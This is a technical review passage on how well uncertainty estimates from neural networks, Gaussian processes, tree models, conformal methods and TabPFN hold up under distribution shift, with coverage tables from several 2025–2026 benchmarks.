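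The rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from 0.02 to 0.61, depending on the dataset and on which of three uncertainty scores was used. No score was best on all six datasets. Even correct uncertainties gave a correlation of only 0.31 in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that the uncertainty estimates failed. Without a similar simulation for each dataset, it is hard to tell how much the correlations could have been improved.

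The size of the uncertainties was much less reliable. On the hardest tests for refractive index, two networks had nearly the same mean absolute error, 1.60 and 1.55, but average evidential variances of 0.91 and 330,000. The formula for this variance divides by $\nu$ and by $\alpha-1$, so a few materials with either value close to zero can dominate the average.

Tan and colleagues treat a lower average uncertainty as better, which can reward overconfidence. For the stiffness of materials, the network with the lowest average variance had a typical predicted spread of 0.24 and a mean absolute error of 0.35. RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error, so this network's RMSE was at least 0.35 and its spread was too small on average. The most accurate network had an error of 0.10 and a predicted spread of 0.28, so it ranked worse on uncertainty even though its spread was not obviously too small.

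Coverage gives more direct evidence. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that 90% intervals from MC dropout contained between 9% and 72% of the targets, depending on the dataset, and less than 54% on most datasets. These figures alone don't show how much of the shortfall was due to unfamiliar molecules. Dropout intervals were similarly narrow in predictions of forest biomass, where they left out the variation between individual measurements.

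Shifted inputs can also make intervals too wide. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) tests models that predict the energy of groups of atoms on chemical reactions outside their training data. The intervals were much wider on these reactions than on familiar data, and calibration was much worse, which suggests that the intervals had become too wide. The researchers then recalibrated them with conformal prediction, using validation data from the training domain. This improved calibration for a method based on distance from the training data, but did little for two other methods or made them worse. The researchers conclude that the calibration data need to match the test data.

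In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) compared 11 methods for predicting how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down drugs. Nine of their 22 datasets were regression tasks. They grouped molecules that share many structural fragments, then assigned whole groups to training, calibration or testing. The calibration errors therefore come from molecules structurally unlike those in training, as the test errors do. In the image benchmark, by contrast, the validation images resembled the training images. Grouping should help as long as new molecules differ from the training molecules no more than the calibration molecules do.

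An ensemble of ten dropout networks had the best average rank on the 90% interval score and placed between first and fourth on every regression task. Before scoring, Fredsgaard and colleagues added a constant noise variance, fitted on the calibration molecules, to its predictions. This suggests that narrow dropout intervals can be at least partly corrected when suitable calibration data exist.

The dropout ensemble's lead over the four other ensembles, a single dropout network and the boosted-tree model LightGBM was not statistically significant. LightGBM had the best score on three of the nine tasks, even though its intervals came from a single standard deviation per task. Accurate predictions may have made up for this.

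Fredsgaard and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten different divisions of the molecules, five random starts and five test folds. They checked how often a smaller study would have found the same winner. For the interval score, a study with one fold and one random start found the same winner only 39% of the time. With the same number of evaluations, testing on all five folds reproduced the full ranking better than repeating one fold with five random starts. The image benchmark repeated its training runs but kept one test set for most shifts, so its ranking of methods on the skin lesions, for example, could change with images from another clinic.

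## Comparison on engineering data as the shift grows

Most of the image, weather and molecule tests compared ordinary data with a single shifted set. Lawal and colleagues instead split each of seven engineering datasets in three increasingly severe ways and compared 12 methods on every split. Their study shows how coverage changes as test data from the same source move further from the training data.

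### Three steps and seven datasets

Each dataset has a shift variable $v$, such as the age of a concrete specimen, and a threshold on that variable. The first step is a random 70/30 split of the rows on the training side of the threshold. In the second, a row enters the training pool with probability

$$P(\text{training pool}\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5\,z(v)}}$$

where $z(v)$ is the shift variable in standard deviations from its mean. The remaining rows form the test set. A row one standard deviation below the mean has an 82% chance of entering the pool, and a row one above has an 18% chance. The two sets overlap, and the likelihood ratio is proportional to $e^{1.5z}$. In the third step, the hard shift, the models train on one side of the threshold and predict only the other side:

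| Dataset | Target | Hard shift, training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old → older |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% → 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours → hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (a scaled speed) up to 0.35 → higher |
| Naval | Wear of a gas-turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots → 24 to 27 knots |
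| Jet engines | Remaining useful life | One type of fault → two types |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December → after |

In the first five datasets, the shift variable is an input, so the hard shift is extrapolation. In the last two, the inputs still overlap, but their relation to the target changes. The overlapping step isn't a pure covariate shift for those two either, because the training pool for the engines contains a few examples of the new fault, and the overlapping step for air quality depends on calendar time, which the models do not receive.

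### Twelve methods, four of them networks

The networks are a variational Bayesian network, MC dropout, a deep ensemble of five networks and a quantile network. The first three also output a variance. The other methods are a Gaussian process, three tree-based models and four conformal methods. Three of the conformal methods use LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and the fourth uses the Gaussian process, so the study does not show how conformal intervals around a network would behave.

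Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training-side data only, as an engineer would have to before using a model. In each run, they fitted 3 to 12 candidate settings on 80% of the training rows and compared them on the other 20%, usually by interval score. They then refitted the best one on all the training rows. They used five random seeds, at most 3,000 training rows and networks with two hidden layers.

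### Coverage at each step

All the intervals aim for 95% coverage. In this table, each figure is an average over the seven datasets, and the widths and errors are shares of the target's full range:

| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Same, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard | RMSE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 | 0.303 |
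| MC dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 | 0.229 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 | 0.391 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| NGBoost (trees, Gaussian output) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| LightGBM quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 | 0.190 |
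| Split conformal (trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.180 |
| Conformalised quantiles (trees) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.190 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.214 |
| Weighted conformalised quantiles (trees) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88%, few answers | 0.36 | 0.190 |

On the random split, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of targets on every dataset. The Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble had no coverage guarantee, but covered at least 92% on each.

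Under the overlapping shift, average coverage fell by only a few points for most methods. Coverage in the worst subgroup was usually another 5 to 10 points lower. Some of that gap is probably chance, since the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be below their average even for a calibrated method. But in the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and the worst was the one furthest from the training data.

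Under the hard shift, coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The type of shift made more difference than the choice of method. Average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two where the relation changed.

The air-quality shift was the mildest, with coverage between 71% and 92%, but coverage did not recover over the winter. In a run with one seed, the Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of readings in each month from December to March, and the ensemble covered 77% to 84%. Both had covered at least 93% of held-out readings from before December, so testing on those earlier readings did not reveal the coming drop.

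### How much of the loss comes from larger errors

Coverage tended to fall most where the point predictions got much worse. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, the rank correlation between the growth in RMSE and the loss of coverage was 0.74. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, was calculated as if the 77 points were independent, although they come from only seven datasets. One would expect this correlation if the intervals did not widen enough to cover the larger errors.

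A simple calculation gives a baseline. Suppose a method's 95% intervals are right on the random split, its errors are Gaussian, and the errors then grow by a factor $k$ while the widths stay the same. Coverage falls to $2\Phi(1.96/k)-1$. Using the median growth in error across the 11 methods:

| Dataset | Growth in RMSE | Coverage if widths did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant, jet engines | 1.4 times | 84% |
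| Air quality | 2 times | 67% |
| Concrete | 3.6 times | 41% |
| Energy | 5.6 times | 27% |
| Naval | 14 times | 11% |
| Yacht | 70 times | 2% |

These figures average 45% over the seven datasets, while the 11 methods actually averaged 56%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that wider intervals offset only a small part of the growth in error.

Good accuracy did not guarantee good coverage. Split conformal prediction had the lowest RMSE under the hard shift, but it covered only 48% of targets because its interval width is constant. Lawal and colleagues recommend checking the errors as soon as a few true values arrive after deployment. A clear rise in the errors is an easy-to-check sign that the intervals have become unreliable.

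### Why the lack of a winner is not a tie

Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods by interval score on each dataset and used a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differed by more than chance. Under the hard shift, the differences were not significant (p = 0.63). The average ranks ran from 4.4 for the quantile random forest to 7.9 for NGBoost. If the ranks were random, a method's average over seven datasets would have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a spread this wide could easily arise by chance.

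But seven datasets are too few to rule out real differences of that size. In this test, the same average ranks across about 16 datasets would have given a p-value just below 0.05. The authors, too, interpret their result as "no detectable difference", not as equivalence.

The test also cannot detect differences that change direction from one dataset to another. On the energy data, the conformal Gaussian process covered 72% of targets and the quantile random forest 2%, but on air quality the two Gaussian-process methods had the lowest coverage. No method had the best interval score on more than two datasets. The methods therefore behave very differently, but an engineer could not have known in advance which would suit a new dataset.

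### Trees that stop at the edge of the data

A tree-based model divides the inputs at thresholds and predicts one value for each region. Beyond the last threshold, the prediction and the interval stay the same however far the input moves. In the energy data, buildings with 40% glazing needed 25.4 kWh/m² on average, but the quantile forest and the conformalised quantile model predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. Coverage for the tree-based methods was 2% to 4% on the energy data and zero on the yacht data.

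Conformal calibration didn't help because it adjusts the interval by an amount learned at 25% glazing or less, where the interval was in the right place.

Networks can continue a trend beyond the training data, and on the energy data the ensemble's prediction of 24.5 was closer to the truth than the trees'. But averaged over all seven datasets, the networks had larger errors than the trees. Networks that extend a trend in a straight line can predict values far outside the range of the training targets, while trees can't because their predictions level off at the edge of the training data. The ensemble also had a higher RMSE than MC dropout, whereas on California house prices it had a lower one. These averages may depend heavily on one or two datasets.

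### Gaussian processes that cover by being wide

Among the methods that give a prediction for every input, the Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage under the hard shift, and also the widest intervals. How fast the intervals widen depends on the kernel. On the naval data, the most common kernel gave 100% coverage with intervals twice as wide as the target's full range. In hindsight, using that range as the interval for every ship would also have given 100% coverage, at half the width.

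Tuning replaced that kernel with one from the Matérn family, which assumes a rougher function. On the naval data, coverage fell to 80%, with intervals still 1.39 times the full range, and the conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54%. On the energy data, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48%, and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version. The validation rows lay inside the training range, so testing on them could not establish which kernel would work outside it.

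### Ensembles with the right order and the wrong scale

The deep ensemble's intervals were wider where its errors were larger. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65 under the hard shift, compared with about 0.22 for the tree-based quantile methods and about zero for split conformal prediction. But the ensemble's intervals were far too narrow. A correct Gaussian 95% interval is 3.92 times as wide as the RMSE, while the ensemble's average width was 1.1 times its average RMSE.

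Widening every interval by the same factor could restore coverage. The right factor depends on errors in the new conditions, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on the training side would be large enough. Error grew between 1.4-fold and 70-fold depending on the dataset, so no single factor would suit them all.

### An audit of weighted conformal intervals

Weighted conformalised quantile regression is the only one of the 12 methods that can return an infinite interval, which amounts to giving no answer. It uses the same quantile model as the unweighted version and estimates likelihood ratios with a classifier. On the six datasets with the logistic overlapping split, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and worst-subgroup coverage from 83% to 92%.

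The cost was unanswered inputs in the smaller datasets:

| Dataset | Overlapping: effective sample size | Unanswered | Hard: effective sample size | Unanswered | Coverage of answers, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | none |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | none |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | none |
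| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Lawal and colleagues repeated the overlapping step with the exact likelihood ratios to check whether poorly estimated weights had caused the refusals. The method then left 28% of inputs unanswered instead of 26%, and coverage of the answers was about the same. The exact weights were more uneven on the concrete data, which reduced the effective sample size from 38 to 28. A better classifier would therefore not have reduced the refusals, but more calibration data from the under-represented region probably would have.

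Under the hard shift, the method gave no answer for 85% of inputs on average, and for 98% on the five extrapolation datasets, where giving no answer was reasonable. The effective sample size was a poor warning of this because its formula leaves out the new input's own weight. On the concrete dataset, it was higher under the hard shift than under the overlapping one, yet the share of unanswered inputs rose from 26% to 97%.

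The few answers the method gave were not always reliable. On concrete, it answered about eight inputs per seed and covered 67% of them. If true coverage were 95%, eight answers would include a miss less than half the time, but these included two or three on average. Some of the misses may be repeats, since every seed used the same 281 test specimens. Coverage was good on jet engines and air quality, although no guarantee applied there because the relation between inputs and outputs had changed.

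### Calibration and tuning on familiar data

Even a random split can make intervals look better than they are. The jet-engine data contain many rows per engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration rows at random, the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines, so the calibration errors were too small. Split conformal coverage on new engines was 96% when they kept each engine's rows together, but 90% when they split rows at random. The random split also lowered coverage in the worst subgroup from 90% to 78% and made the intervals about a quarter narrower. Fredsgaard and colleagues had grouped similar molecules to avoid the same problem.

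Tuning helped only while the test data resembled the training data. The rank correlation between a setting's gains on validation and test rows was 0.33 on the random split, 0.40 under the overlapping shift and 0.04 under the hard shift, where the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases. Individual changes could still be large. The tuned kernel made the conformal Gaussian process's interval score 419% worse on the naval data and 60% better on the energy data.

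The main result also held with default settings throughout, with average coverage of 37% to 73% under the hard shift. Lawal and colleagues conclude that assurance outside the range of the data has to come from physical knowledge, new measurements or a refusal to predict.

### How TabPFN produces a distribution

All the networks in that comparison started from random weights on each dataset. TabPFN, a network for tabular data, is already trained. A bank would give it the whole Oslo table and a new flat's features, and it would return a distribution for the price without further training.

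Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how this works. The developers choose a prior over ways of generating tables. Pretraining repeatedly draws a synthetic table from this prior, hides some of its targets, and adjusts the weights to predict them from the remaining rows. Because the expected NLL is lowest for the correct distribution, a perfectly trained network would return

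$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the user's table and $\theta$ a possible process behind it. This is the Bayesian average from before, but over the synthetic processes in the prior instead of the weights of one network. Its uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs depends on what those processes do there and on how well the network approximates the average.

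According to *FIRE* (2026), TabPFN divides the target's range into fixed buckets and gives each a probability. Adding these up gives the cumulative distribution, and interpolating within a bucket gives any quantile. For example, if 93% of the probability lies below 4.6 million kroner and 97% below 4.8 million, the 95th percentile is 4.7 million. The distribution does not have to be Gaussian and can have a long upper tail or several peaks, but it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

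### TabPFN against Gaussian processes

Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes on six mathematical functions and two real datasets. They used 95% intervals and reported medians over 20 training sets. They fitted the Gaussian processes with their own software, using its default settings.

Neither the Gaussian process nor TabPFN was consistently better. On the Griewank function with 10 inputs, 400 examples and little noise, the Gaussian process had an interval score of 0.033 and TabPFN 0.469 (lower is better). On a buckling problem with only 40 examples, TabPFN's RMSE was more than twice the Gaussian process's, but its interval score was better, at 0.656 compared with 1.567. The Gaussian process's intervals there were so narrow that penalties for misses made up 97% of its score. Changing the kernel improved the Gaussian process considerably on two other functions.

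The share due to penalties also gives a rough idea of calibration, since it is about 16% for correct Gaussian 95% intervals. TabPFN's share was 5% on that Griewank problem, which suggests its intervals were wider than necessary. On the largest training sets from the two real datasets, its share was 20% and 22%, which suggests that the intervals were slightly too narrow or the errors had heavy tails.

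Calibration was also reasonable but imperfect in other tests without a deliberate shift. In nine examples from *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's own intervals covered 88% to 95% of targets, and conformal versions covered close to 95% in all nine. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) found that the foundation models were especially well calibrated on small datasets, but networks trained for the task sometimes did better on larger ones.

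Johnson and colleagues did not test a shift, because their test inputs covered the same region as the training inputs and their test sets from real data were random subsets of that data.

### Regression tests of pretrained networks under shift

*From Tables to Time* (2025) explains that pretraining for TabPFN v2 splits each synthetic table at random, so the hidden targets usually lie within the range of the visible ones. In forecasting, the model's predictions stayed within or close to the range of the values it had seen, even when the true values moved outside it. On the yacht data, resistance rises steeply beyond the training speeds, so such a model could fail much as the trees did.

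Version 2.5 seems less restricted. In *TabularMath* (2026), which builds tables from arithmetic problems, its predictions followed the targets beyond the training range. The median share of variance explained was 0.999 on random splits and 0.76 outside the range. The typical error therefore rose from about 3% to 49% of the spread of the targets. An interval would have to widen about fifteenfold to match this increase, but the published comparison scores only point predictions.

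*Beyond IID* (2026), the largest test with realistic splits, has the same limitation because it scores regression by RMSE alone, which doesn't measure uncertainty. It compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Some datasets used later data as the test set, and others used unseen groups, such as a new hospital. Pretrained models were competitive on up to 100,000 training rows but weaker on new groups. Several of the study's authors helped develop the pretrained models. If coverage falls with accuracy, as it did for the engineering methods, intervals may be overconfident on new groups.

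Two studies do report intervals for gaps in the data or for forecasts. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) predicts soil properties between a few vertical soundings in synthetic cross-sections. TabPFN's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of values and were wider in the gaps between soundings. Kriging, a form of Gaussian process, covered 90.8% with much wider intervals. A third model's dropout-based intervals covered only 13.9%. This is good evidence on how intervals perform in gaps inside the data's range, but coverage was measured overall, so it could be different in the widest gaps.

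*Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) compares its own model with a forecasting version of TabPFN on electricity prices, solar power and air quality. The TabPFN version's intervals were too narrow more often. Forecasting models always predict later data, but these results do not separate the effect of a shift from ordinary miscalibration.

The clearest test of a shift uses data on galaxies. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (Paulin, Jung and Benczúr, 2026) used TabPFN-3.5 to predict redshift, a measure related to distance, from a galaxy's brightness and colours. On galaxies like those in training, the model's NLL was −2.34 and the largest gap between stated and observed cumulative frequencies was 0.005. On a sample with shifted inputs, restricted to the range of redshifts that a rival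 model allowed, the NLL rose to −1.66 and the gap to 0.12.

The typical density at the true redshift therefore halved, although some of that loss may be because the new galaxies are harder to predict. With a gap of 0.12, TabPFN did not stay calibrated. Each end of an interval can be off by up to 12 percentage points, so a 90% interval could cover as little as 66%, though coverage could still be close to 90% if both ends are off in the same direction. Paulin and colleagues' Gaussian-process density model did worse than TabPFN under the shift and failed on this sample.

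### Separate evidence from classification

Tests on classifiers give broadly similar results but little evidence about intervals. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on loan repayment, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. Performance generally fell on the shifted test sets, and the models that did best on ordinary data tended to remain the best. The models were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking and not calibration.

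Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, warn that these classifiers can fail without visible signs, because pretraining always draws the known and hidden rows from the same process. A version of TabPFN pretrained on drifting data did not close the gap on their 14 datasets. They propose an alarm that briefly retrains the model's output layers. The retraining pushes the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on labelled familiar examples. If the model can do both easily, the batch is probably unfamiliar. The alarm relies on class labels, so a regression version would need a different way to define disagreement.
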